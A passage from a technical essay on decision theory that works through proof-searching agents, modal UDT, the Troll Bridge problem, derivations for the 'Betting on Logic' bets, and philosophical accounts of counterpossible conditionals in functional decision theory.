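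Soares and Fallenstein say that this follows from the consistency of PA, which means only that PA doesn't prove a contradiction. With an oracle, the agent needs the stronger assumption of soundness. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so adding this axiom doesn't create a contradiction. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so the enlarged system can use the false axiom to prove that the agent's first search succeeds and that the agent therefore takes one box. It then proves vacuously that if the agent takes both boxes, it gets 1,001,000. The first search actually fails, because the enlarged system is consistent. The second search finds the vacuous proof, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

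When the agent searches for proofs in PA itself, it takes one box, but PA can't prove that it does. If PA could prove it, the vacuous proof about taking both boxes would exist here too, and the agent would take both. PA can prove the output of every ordinary program that halts, but this agent uses an oracle, so it isn't an ordinary program. This will matter for Bob's bets, where the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent.

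Slepnev and Nesov's agent gets the same protection from an explicit first step, called "playing chicken with the universe" or the *chicken rule*. If the agent finds a proof that it won't give some output, it immediately gives that output. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. The agent can then gather its proofs about payoffs in any order and choose the output with the highest proven payoff.

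None of this helps with the program that always outputs Low, since that program doesn't choose by searching for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein are troubled by this failure because they wanted a procedure that could identify the best action available to any agent. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to express what would happen if a program acted differently.

### Modal agents

Researchers describe such agents in provability logic to prove general results about them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced *modal agents*, idealised agents whose choices depend on which formulas PA proves. It describes them in Gödel–Löb logic, a simple provability logic in which □ means "it is provable that" and Löb's theorem is an axiom.

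One of these agents, FairBot, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If PA proved that both cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate. The theorem that makes one agent take $5 therefore also lets two programs cooperate without communication or repeated play.

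*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate a proof-searching program into this logic. Each question to the oracle becomes a formula with □ in front of it, and the agent's output becomes a combination of these formulas. The agent's formulas and the world's formulas refer to each other, but a theorem about the logic guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. We can then calculate the agent's output without an oracle. *Modal UDT* is the translated version of the agent that tests payoffs from the highest down.

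*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any other modal decision theory on problems where the logic can prove that the payoff depends only on the agent's output, and not on how the agent arrived at it. If modal UDT uses a sound proof system that can prove what the other theory outputs and what payoff it gets, modal UDT gets at least as much. Any agent that gives the other theory's output receives the same payoff, so the system can also prove that this output leads to this payoff for modal UDT. The search will stop there unless it has already stopped at something at least as good.

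An earlier version of the result gave the agent an extra axiom for each problem, stating the utility of every output, which came close to telling it the answer. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that one kind of axiom, a sufficiently strong statement of consistency, is enough for all such problems. The weakest such statement is that PA is consistent, the next is that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on. For instance, suppose the first of two outputs wins if PA is consistent and the second wins if it isn't. PA can't prove which output wins, so an agent that uses only PA falls back on its default, which may be wrong. If the agent also assumes that PA is consistent, it proves that the first output wins and chooses it.

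One limit on these results is that, for any modal agent, one can construct an "evil" problem that calculates what that agent would output, pays the second-best amount for that output, and pays the best amount for anything else. The payoff depends only on the output, yet an agent that outputs something different does better. The optimality result still holds because a version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can solve this problem, although that version has an evil problem of its own. It is also debatable whether the original agent has made a mistake, because if it had given a different output, the problem would have calculated that output instead and still paid the second-best amount.

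The other limit concerns payoffs that depend on what PA *proves* about the output. Suppose an agent can output a or b, and it wins one problem if and only if PA proves that it outputs a, and another if and only if PA proves that it outputs b. Always outputting a wins the first, and always outputting b wins the second, but no modal agent wins both. If PA were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed, and the agent would give the same output in both problems. So if its outputs differ, PA must be consistent, and PA can prove this implication. To win both, the agent would need PA to prove that it outputs a in the first problem and b in the second. PA would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Betting on Logic also pays according to what PA proves, so the optimality results don't cover it.

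### Troll Bridge

Testing payoffs in the right order, or playing chicken, stops the agent from taking $5 instead of $10. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which agents with these safeguards still reach a strange conclusion, and Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading through the stream instead. If it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. As far as anyone knows, PA is consistent, so a program that simply crosses gets 10.

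Consider an agent that crosses if PA proves that crossing pays 10, and otherwise takes the stream. PA can reason about it as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent's search has succeeded, and PA can verify this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
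5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

This shows that if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent takes the stream.

Demski finds it crazy that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, when it should at most be unsure. The agent reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

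Eisenstat had published the problem without the troll in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. He locates the trouble in the step from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the crossing, so this step reasons backwards from effect to cause. That is valid in logic, but it isn't how one works out the consequences of an action. In a causal diagram, an intervention prevents this kind of inference by cutting the arrows into the act. Eisenstat says that logic has no good equivalent yet.

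Eisenstat was arguing against a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, which uses the lengths of proofs to decide what would follow from an action. When PA proves two conflicting conditionals about the same action, the one with the much shorter proof is supposed to give the real consequence. Eisenstat lets the agent search only for proofs up to some length. The proof that crossing is bad then stays short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that crossing yields 10 has to be longer than the limit, because otherwise the agent would find it and cross. The conjecture therefore implies that the explosion is the real consequence of crossing.

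A reader of Demski's post thinks the agent's reasoning is sane. The reader argues that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replies that a chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that she must have gone mad to make it and will therefore play the rest of the game badly. Her only reason to avoid the move would then be that it looks mad, which it does only because she avoids it.

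The reader's defence is reasonable for an agent that can act only on proofs, but much less convincing for the agent Demski considers next, which can weigh risks. This agent assigns probabilities and is certain of anything PA proves. Under its own chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and stays off the bridge if it gives staying off a probability of zero. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and stays off if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

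Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 would again make it true, and by Löb's theorem, PA does prove it. The argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Even if the explosion gave a payoff of −0.000001, the agent would pass up the 10 for crossing safely, because it is certain that the bridge would explode.

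One reader, Stuart, objects that the proof depends on what the agent does by default, and Demski replies that one can adjust the troll to match any default. Making the agent sometimes cross at random, so that it learns from experience, doesn't help either, because the troll can also punish crossings made for no good reason. Demski finds it even more frustrating that some learning agents may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. But an agent that learns only by trial and error, without reasoning about proofs, will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that the bridge is safe.

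Demski thinks a proof-based agent is a kind of EDT agent. It adds "I cross" to what it knows and looks at what follows, just as an EDT agent treats its act as evidence. He regards Troll Bridge as a better version of the smoking lesion problem, with inconsistency in place of the lesion, crossing in place of smoking and the explosion in place of cancer. In both problems, the agent avoids an act because the act would be a sign of something wrong inside it. This comparison seems right, and it counts against treating proof search as a precise statement of FDT, since FDT is supposed to recommend smoking.

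Every version of Troll Bridge that Demski presents depends on some form of the chicken rule. But without that rule or something like it, the agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says he would block the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". Suppose the agent estimates the value of crossing separately from what it can prove, and the estimate stays at 10 even on the supposition that PA proves otherwise. On that supposition, the agent would cross because crossing looked best, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing is bad would then not imply that crossing is bad, so Löb's theorem would not apply. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that estimates values in this way.

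## Which bet does a proof-searching agent take?

In Betting on Logic, a proof-based agent has to prove statements about a payoff that depends on what PA proves about the agent. If the agent is an ordinary program that eventually stops searching for proofs, Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm takes Bet 2 and wins 1. If the agent has a halting oracle, the same algorithm can take Bet 2 and lose 10. Nobody seems to have published these calculations, so the derivations below are new except where they cite a source.

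Bob's bets look like this as a world program:

```
world():
    if PA proves "agent() = Bet 2":
        return 10 if agent() = "Bet 1", otherwise 1
    otherwise:
        return −1 if agent() = "Bet 1", otherwise −10
```

### An agent with a limit on proof length

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an early design that searches only for proofs up to a maximum length. With such a limit, Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm always stops and needs no oracle. It goes through the payoffs 10, 1, −1 and −10 in that order. For each payoff, it looks for a proof that taking Bet 1 implies that payoff, then for a proof that taking Bet 2 does. It takes the bet in the first proof it finds.

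PA can prove that Bet 2 pays 1:

1. Suppose the agent outputs Bet 2.
2. Then there is a finite record of its run, ending in that output.
3. Checking the record line by line gives a PA proof that the agent outputs Bet 2.
4. So P is true, and Bet 2 pays 1.

PA can verify step 3 for programs in general, without carrying out this run, so the proof's length depends mainly on the length of the agent's source code. Raising the search limit hardly changes the proof's length, so the proof will fit within a large enough limit.

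The agent tests three other statements before it reaches this one. If PA is sound, it finds no proof of any of them:

- "If the agent outputs Bet 1, it gets 10." On finding a proof of this, the agent would output Bet 1 and would have to get 10. But Bet 1 pays 10 only if PA proves that the agent outputs Bet 2, which would be false.
- "If the agent outputs Bet 2, it gets 10." The agent would output Bet 2 and get 1, so the statement would be false.
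- "If the agent outputs Bet 1, it gets 1." The agent would output Bet 1, which pays either 10 or −1.

The agent therefore finds the proof that Bet 2 pays 1 and takes Bet 2. Since the agent is a program that stops, PA proves that it takes Bet 2, so P is true and the agent wins 1.

If PA proves that the agent takes Bet 2, it also proves vacuously that Bet 1 pays 10. The agent tests that statement first, but it doesn't find the vacuous proof. The proof has to establish what the agent outputs, for instance by writing out its entire search, and every such proof is longer than the limit. This is consistent with the argument above, which rules out only proofs that the agent would find.

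If the proof limit is too short, the agent finds no proof and defaults to the first output on its list, which loses 1 if it is Bet 1 and wins 1 if it is Bet 2. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects that a proof limit is a "magic constant" that can't be derived from the world program. That is a reasonable objection to the design, but it matters little for the bets, because every limit above a certain length gives the same result.

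### Why PA can't put a price on Bet 1

The agent never works out what Bet 1 would pay. A defender of FDT would say it pays −1. But the usual argument for that figure assumes that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent PA would prove P whatever the agent outputs. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't complete this argument.

No other argument works for a program that outputs Bet 1. PA can't prove that Bet 1 pays −1 to such a program. PA proves that the program outputs Bet 1, so it would then also prove that P is false, which means proving that there is something PA doesn't prove. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA would have proved its own consistency. PA also can't prove that Bet 1 pays 10 to such a program, because it would then prove its own inconsistency, which is false if PA is sound. PA therefore proves no payoff for Bet 1 for any program that takes it. For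 a program that takes Bet 2, PA proves that Bet 1 pays −1, but it also proves every other payoff for Bet 1, because the if-clause is false.

The limited agent would therefore take Bet 2 even if it tested the payoffs in some other order. If it started with the lowest payoff, for example, it still could not prove that Bet 1 pays −1 and act on that proof, because it would then be a program that takes Bet 1, and no such proof exists for those programs. "Bet 2 pays 1" is the only statement about a bet and a payoff that the agent can both prove and act on.

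With stronger axioms, the agent can work out what both bets pay. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves a lemma that applies here, using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If a program provably stops within a given number of steps, then ZFC proves the equivalence between the program giving a certain output and PA proving that it does. If the program gives the output, PA can prove this from the record of the run. If PA proves that the program gives the output, then it does, because PA is sound, which ZFC can prove and PA can't. An agent that searches for proofs in ZFC can therefore establish that Bet 1 pays −1 and Bet 2 pays 1. PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" is also enough. If Bob then rewrites P so that it is about what the stronger system proves, the difficulty returns, since that system can't prove its own consistency either.

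### Agents that need a price for every bet

The limited agent succeeds partly because it acts as soon as it has one good proof. Slepnev and Nesov's agent needs a proven payoff for each output before it chooses. Its instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair" if it can't find one for every output.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* describes a similar agent that has no oracle. It searches for proofs until it has found at least one payoff for each output. It then applies the chicken rule, looking for proofs that it won't give some output, with a length limit far greater than the length of any proof it has used so far. Suppose that if it finds no such proof, it takes the output with the higher proven payoff. When output 1 yields 5 and any other output yields 10, the first search soon succeeds.

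If PA is sound, this agent never places a bet with Bob. To place Bet 1, it would need a proof of what Bet 1 pays, and PA has no such proof about a program that takes Bet 1. It also can't place Bet 2 through the chicken rule, because that would require a proof of something false. The remaining possibility is that it takes Bet 2 because it values Bet 1 no higher than Bet 2.

Suppose the agent has proved that Bet 1 pays −1. Then PA plus the statement "the agent takes Bet 1" proves that PA is consistent and that PA proves this statement. The combined system therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. So PA proves that the agent doesn't take Bet 1, and this proof is only somewhat longer than the one the agent started with. The agent finds it while applying the chicken rule and takes Bet 1, but that is already ruled out. The first search must therefore never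 end.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested valuing an output at 0 when the agent can't prove that the output pays more. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a world where some outputs have no provable payoff. With a proof limit, this rule would value Bet 1 at 0 and Bet 2 at 1, so the agent would take Bet 2. The 0 is arbitrary, though. If Bob reduced all four payoffs by 2, the agent would value both bets at 0, even though Bet 2 would still leave it 2 better off than Bet 1.

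### An agent with unlimited search

With a halting oracle, the agent's output may depend on the absence of a proof, which no finite calculation can confirm. Its run may then have no finite record that can be checked in PA, so the agent can take Bet 2 without PA proving that it does.

One commenter on *betting on logic* came close to this point, arguing that if an algorithm makes different decisions in two worlds, PA proves different things about it in those worlds. The commenter added that this might fail because PA can't prove everything that is true. That qualification applies to the idealised agent, but not to an ordinary program that stops.

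The idealised version of the agent tests Bet 1 before Bet 2 at each payoff, so it first checks whether PA proves that Bet 1 pays 10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this along with everything else, and the agent would take Bet 1. This argument can be formalised in PA, so if PA proved that the agent takes Bet 2, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do. P is therefore false, and the agent should take Bet 1 because it can get only −1 from Bet 1 or −10 from Bet 2.

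The agent takes Bet 2. This can be calculated using provability logic, by working out whether each statement is true or false at each of a series of depths, numbered from 0. "PA proves X" is true at a given depth if X is true at every lower depth. Depth 0 has no lower depths, so every statement of the form "PA proves X" is true there, as if PA were inconsistent. At depth 1, PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. For statements built only from provability and logical connectives, the truth value eventually stops changing as the depth increases, and this final value is the statement's actual truth value.

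| Depth | First test to succeed | Bet taken | P | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bet 1 pays 10 | Bet 1 | True | 10 |
| 1 | Bet 1 pays 10 | Bet 1 | False | −1 |
| 2 | Bet 2 pays 10 | Bet 2 | False | −10 |
| 3 and above | Bet 2 pays −10 | Bet 2 | False | −10 |

At depth 0 every test succeeds, so the agent acts on the first one and takes Bet 1. P is also true, so Bet 1 pays 10. At depth 1 the same test succeeds because Bet 1 paid 10 at depth 0, so the agent takes Bet 1 again. But P is now false because the agent didn't take Bet 2 at depth 0, so the agent gets −1.

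At depth 2 the first test fails because of the −1. The agent next tests whether it gets 10 if it takes Bet 2. It took Bet 1 at both lower depths, so this conditional is vacuously true at both, and the agent takes Bet 2. P is false, so the agent gets −10.

From depth 3 on, every test fails except the last, which checks whether Bet 2 pays −10. Bet 2 paid −10 at depth 2, so PA doesn't prove that it pays anything better. Bet 1 paid 10 at one depth and −1 at another, so PA proves no single payoff for it. The agent takes Bet 2 because it has proved that Bet 2 loses 10.

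When the puzzle was introduced, the payoff of −10 seemed impossible only because the agent was an ordinary program that stops. A halting oracle keeps the agent's output just beyond what the formal system can determine. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* counts this as an advantage because it protects the agent from spurious proofs. But Bob pays according to what the formal system can determine, so here the same feature costs the agent money.

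### Test order, defaults and an extra axiom

The idealised agent's result depends on details that made no difference to the limited agent:

| Tested first at each payoff | Axioms | Default | Bet taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | PA | Either | Bet 2 | −10 |
| Bet 1 | PA and "PA is consistent" | Either | Bet 1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | Either set | Bet 1 | Bet 1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | Either set | Bet 2 | Bet 2 | −10 |

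If the agent uses PA and tests Bet 2 first, it takes Bet 2 at depth 0 and gets 1, takes Bet 1 at depths 1 and 2 and gets 10 and then −1, and takes Bet 2 at depth 3 and gets −10. These are all four of Bob's payoffs, two for each bet. From depth 4 on, the agent can't prove a payoff for either bet, so it takes its default. P is false, so a default of Bet 1 loses 1 and a default of Bet 2 loses 10.

The extra axiom helps the version that tests Bet 1 first. "PA is consistent" is false at depth 0, so an agent with this axiom can ignore what happens there. At every other depth, Bet 1 pays −1 when the agent takes it. The agent proves this and takes Bet 1. Its axioms also imply that Bet 2 would pay −10. The critic of FDT compares these two payoffs when P is false, and the comparison is correct for this agent because PA can't prove that the agent takes Bet 2.

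Slepnev and Nesov's version does no better when it uses PA alone. Bet 1 pays 10 at one depth and −1 at another, whichever output the agent checks first under the chicken rule. The agent therefore can't assign Bet 1 a single value, and it breaks down. A program that outputs Bet 2 without searching wins 1.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how much test order can matter even in simpler problems. Its agent has an oracle. For each output, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and remembers the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen finds that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tests first for each output. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the 5 if it first tests whether taking the 5 pays 5 and whether taking the 10 pays 0.

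The only order that guarantees the best result starts with the highest possible payoff for every output, which has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen doesn't find this wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and it isn't clear whether the agent would delete the rule from its code if it could.

His guarantee also assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's output and that PA can prove what each available output would pay. Bob's bets violate both assumptions for the idealised agent, since P depends on what PA proves and PA can't settle what Bet 1 would pay, so starting with the payoff of 10 doesn't help the agent.

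### Solving such problems by calculation

In online discussions of Ahmed's original Betting on the Past, some proponents of UDT say that UDT takes Bet 2. One of them recommends the proof-based version as a general method. He argues that any set-up involving prediction, commitment or probability can be expressed as a few self-referential sentences in PA or provability logic, which are certain to have truth values. Provability logic is also decidable, meaning that a program can always work out whether a formula is a theorem, so a computer could solve all such problems. The method also handles a coin toss if the agent ranks pairs of outcomes, one for heads and one for tails.

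A sceptic in the same discussion suspected that this is only an elaborate way of computing the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. He had not found a formally specified problem in which EDT and UDT give different answers, leaving aside problems about ignoring what one has observed.

The proponents seem to be right about Ahmed's problem. Under Bob's original wording, P is true exactly when Alice takes Bet 2, so her payoff depends only on her output. Written as a world program, the problem pays −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. Even the idealised agent can prove both payoffs by reading the program, so it takes Bet 2 and wins 1.

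Betting on Logic is harder because P is about what PA proves. A computer can still work out the result, as in the tables of depths, but provability logic describes an idealised agent. If an ordinary program that halts takes Bet 2, P must be true, but the idealised agent's taking Bet 2 doesn't guarantee this.

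## What can it mean to suppose that a fixed function gives a different output?

A proof-based agent only looks for proofs of conditionals, so it never has to imagine its program behaving differently, but an agent following FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it does. If the agent facing Bob is an ordinary program that outputs "Bet 2", then to evaluate Bet 1 it must suppose that the same program, given the same input, outputs "Bet 1". What a program outputs is a mathematical fact, so this could not have been true, any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been something other than 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-clause a *counterpossible*.

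### Why every such conditional comes out true

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the usual account of sentences about what would have happened. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by their similarity to the actual world. "If Alice had missed the bus, she would have walked" is true if she walks in the most similar worlds where she misses the bus. If the if-clause is true in no possible world, no world can make the sentence false, so the account counts it as true. On this account, "if the program output Bet 1, P would be false" and "if the program output Bet 1, P would be true" are therefore both true.

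This makes FDT's formula give absurd results. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek writes the formula as a sum over states, with the payoff in each state multiplied by the probability that the state would hold if the agent's algorithm favoured the option being evaluated. An agent that is certain it outputs Bet 2 gives both conditionals about Bet 1 a probability of 1. Bet 1 is then worth 10 + (−1) = 9, while Bet 2, which involves no impossible supposition, is worth 1. By this formula, the agent should switch to Bet 1. But if Bob charged a fee of 9 whichever bet the agent took, Bet 1 would be worth 1 + (−10) = −9 and Bet 2 would be worth −8, so the agent should stay with Bet 2. A fee that the agent pays either way can't be a reason to change bets, but it changes the result here because the two probabilities for Bet 1 add up to 2.

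### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published some of his complaints. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he reaches the same problem by looking at how mathematicians argue. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together, adds one, and derives a contradiction. Mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood (the principle of explosion). Suppose FDT in fact recommends one-boxing. By this rule, if it had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have held a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz says FDT is doomed if suppositions about its output work this way.

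His second objection is that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. While the agent supposes that it outputs Bet 1, it presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, since it couldn't calculate anything if it were unsure whether 0 = 1. But those axioms entail that it outputs Bet 2. It therefore gives the axioms a probability of 1 and one of their consequences a probability of 0, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares justify maximising expected utility with a theorem by James Joyce, which derives the rule from axioms about an agent's preferences and judgements of likelihood. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes an agent's probabilities remain coherent when it supposes something, so FDT can't use it as it stands.

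Schwarz also asks which other outputs would change. A decision function has an output for every problem, so when the agent supposes that the function outputs a different bet with Bob, it has to know whether the function's output in Newcomb's problem stays the same. If that output changes too, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of some other act in an unrelated problem.

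Yudkowsky and Soares expected an objection of this kind and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Mathematicians are comfortable reasoning about what would follow if it were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent has a narrower task, because it only needs to know how things like forecasts would change. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example. If computers could quickly solve a certain large class of hard problems, the encryption that protects the Internet would fail. This seems true, and would still seem true if someone proved that computers could not do this.

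The twin prime example fits an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do, since such an agent can treat both outputs as open and give them ordinary probabilities. It fits less well once the agent knows its output. The encryption example fits that case better, but it only shows that people make such counterfactual judgements with some confidence and doesn't explain what makes them correct.

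*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, tries to use explosion to find the output that FDT recommends. If the agent supposes any other output, it can prove anything, including 0 = 1, but it can't prove 0 = 1 if it supposes the recommended one. So the agent could discard every scenario in which it can prove 0 = 1, and the one left would contain the right choice. According to the post, this probably won't work, partly because failing to find a proof that a scenario is consistent doesn't show that it is inconsistent. A more basic problem is that the test only identifies what the program in fact outputs, so if the program takes Bet 1 and loses 1, Bet 1 passes the test.

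### Impossible worlds

One answer to explosion is to add impossible worlds to the ranking. The philosopher Daniel Nolan defended this approach in 1997. In one of his examples, if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Squaring the circle is impossible, but the sentence seems true and its opposite false. The extended account gives this result because the children don't care in the most similar impossible worlds where Hobbes succeeds. An impossible world need not contain everything that follows from what is true in it, so a single impossibility doesn't bring in all the others. Jens Christian Bjerring, whose work on counterpossibles Yudkowsky and Soares cite, has criticised the standard version of this account, in which impossible worlds settle every question.

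For the bets, everything depends on the ranking. If the program in fact outputs Bet 2, there are at least three kinds of impossible world where it outputs Bet 1:

| What PA proves in the impossible world | P | Bet 1 pays |
|---|---|---|
| That the program outputs Bet 1, and not that it outputs Bet 2 | False | −1 |
| Exactly what it proves in the actual world | True | 10 |
| Everything | True | 10 |

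A defender of Bet 2 will say that the first kind is most similar to the actual world, because proofs still match outputs there. A critic will prefer the second kind, because no theorem changes there. The account doesn't determine which is right, so it settles nothing about P until someone supplies a ranking.

Kocurek doubts that any one ranking works in every case, and suggests developing rankings for particular uses. Artificial agents might even use machine learning to find which rankings earn the most utility in typical problems. In Betting on Logic, an agent that ranks the first kind of world highest takes Bet 2 and wins 1, and one that ranks the second kind highest takes Bet 1 and loses 1, so training would favour the first ranking. That may be a sensible way to build an agent, but it can't justify Bet 2 to a critic, because the ranking was supposed to explain why Bet 2 is the better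 choice and the agent adopts the ranking because Bet 2 wins.

### Diagrams with mathematical nodes

A second group of philosophers instead extends causal models by adding nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. To suppose that such a fact is different, one intervenes on its node, as a CDT agent intervenes on its act. One leaves the axioms that led to the original value unchanged and disregards what they entail about the altered node. Explosion can't start because the intervention has removed the link between the axioms and that node.

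Soares and Fallenstein tried to build a decision theory this way before turning to proof search. In their diagram, each algorithm has its own "logical node", with arrows to the physical events it controls. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, a single node for the shared algorithm has arrows to both players' actions. As in FDT, the agent chooses by setting that node to each action in turn.

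They found two obstacles, the first of which is drawing the diagram. A detailed model of the world contains transistors or atoms, and the agent has to work out which algorithms they run. It must recognise its own algorithm even if the other player's version is in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It must also represent partial matches. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The correct diagram gives the opponent's action two parents, the agent's algorithm and a source of chance. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent that looked only for perfect copies of itself would miss the connection and defect.

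The second obstacle is working out how a change spreads from one logical node to another. If an opponent's program runs the agent's program and copies the result, changing the agent's output clearly changes the opponent's. Soares and Fallenstein couldn't say what happens to a program that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or to one that uses a rough model of the agent. They asked what it means for one logical fact to affect another, and which laws of logic fail when we suppose that an algorithm gives an output it doesn't actually give. They weren't sure these questions have answers.

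The second obstacle is more serious for the bets. P falls between the clear case and the unclear ones. It refers to the agent's program explicitly, but a machine can search for a proof of P by reading the program's code without running it. If the diagram has an arrow from the agent's output to P, then P is false when the agent imagines taking Bet 1; otherwise its truth value doesn't change. The method can be used to calculate the consequences of an arrow, but not to decide where to put it.

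Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT is underspecified too, since it isn't obvious how to draw a diagram in which the agent's action is a single node. But experiments can settle where many causal arrows go, whereas nobody can change a program's output to test how the theorems of arithmetic depend on it.

### Letting the algorithm vary from world to world

Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. The number eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, because there might have been seven or nine planets. "The number of planets" refers to different numbers in different possible worlds, while "eight" always refers to the same one. Similarly, "the agent's algorithm" can refer to whichever algorithm the agent runs in the world under discussion. "The agent's algorithm outputs Bet 1" is then a contingent claim, true in some possible worlds and false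 in others.

Schwarz had similarly suggested that an agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option, and he couldn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed that the agent follows FDT. Kocurek adds that the contingent reading suits most people better, because few people know what algorithm they use. An agent who doesn't know its algorithm should include that uncertainty in its calculation.

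According to Kocurek, this reading still gives FDT's usual answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the agent had run an algorithm that takes both boxes, a predictor who reads algorithms reliably would have predicted it. The twin prisoner's dilemma looks harder, because if the agent had run a different algorithm, her twin might well still have run the old one. To recommend cooperation, FDT needs the further assumption that they would still have been twins, which the contingent supposition doesn't guarantee.

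On the contingent reading, the agent in Betting on Logic imagines running a different program, so the result again depends on how Bob words P. If P is about whatever program the agent runs, P is false when the agent imagines taking Bet 1, so it takes Bet 2. If P contains the full text of one program, P has the same truth value in every possible world, so the agent takes Bet 1, and it loses 1 if that text is its own code. Kocurek's first proposal therefore removes the impossibility from FDT, but with the second wording it also gives the critic's answer.

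### Agents that are certain of their own code

The contingent reading isn't available to agents who satisfy Kocurek's assumption of *Counterfactual Robustness*. An agent satisfies it if, whenever she supposes that her algorithm gives some output, she remains certain that she is running the same function as before. Given some modest further assumptions, when she supposes that "my algorithm, whatever it is" outputs Bet 1, she is supposing something impossible, that this particular function outputs Bet 1.

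Robustness conflicts with Nolan's principle that every possible world is more similar to the actual world than any impossible world is. The agent runs a different program in some possible worlds, so under this principle she should consider one of those first. Kocurek thinks few people satisfy Robustness, though someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might also be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. Robustness may be a more reasonable assumption for an artificial agent that can read its own source code. The agent facing Bob is a program of this kind, so the problem remains for it.

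For these agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. When the agent supposes that its function outputs Bet 1, it looks for pairs of a world and an interpretation of the agent's language that make "my function outputs Bet 1" true. It then checks what else is true at those pairs. Kocurek developed the idea partly with Ethan Jerzak, and they showed that it yields the same logic of simple conditionals as an account with impossible worlds.

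This also answers Schwarz's objection about probability. The word "not" can mean either the operation the agent uses in its own thinking or the ordinary operation a theorist uses to describe the agent. The laws of probability only need to hold for the theorist's version. An agent that supposes "A and not A" can give that sentence a probability of 1 under a deviant reading of "not". In the theorist's sense, "A and not A" still has a probability of 0, so the agent's probabilities are coherent. Similarly, an agent can be certain of both the sentences that state the axioms and "this program outputs Bet 1" if at least one of these sentences has changed its meaning.

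This seems to be a good answer to the formal objection. But it leaves open which change of meaning the agent should consider, and there are usually many. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several for the claim that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336:

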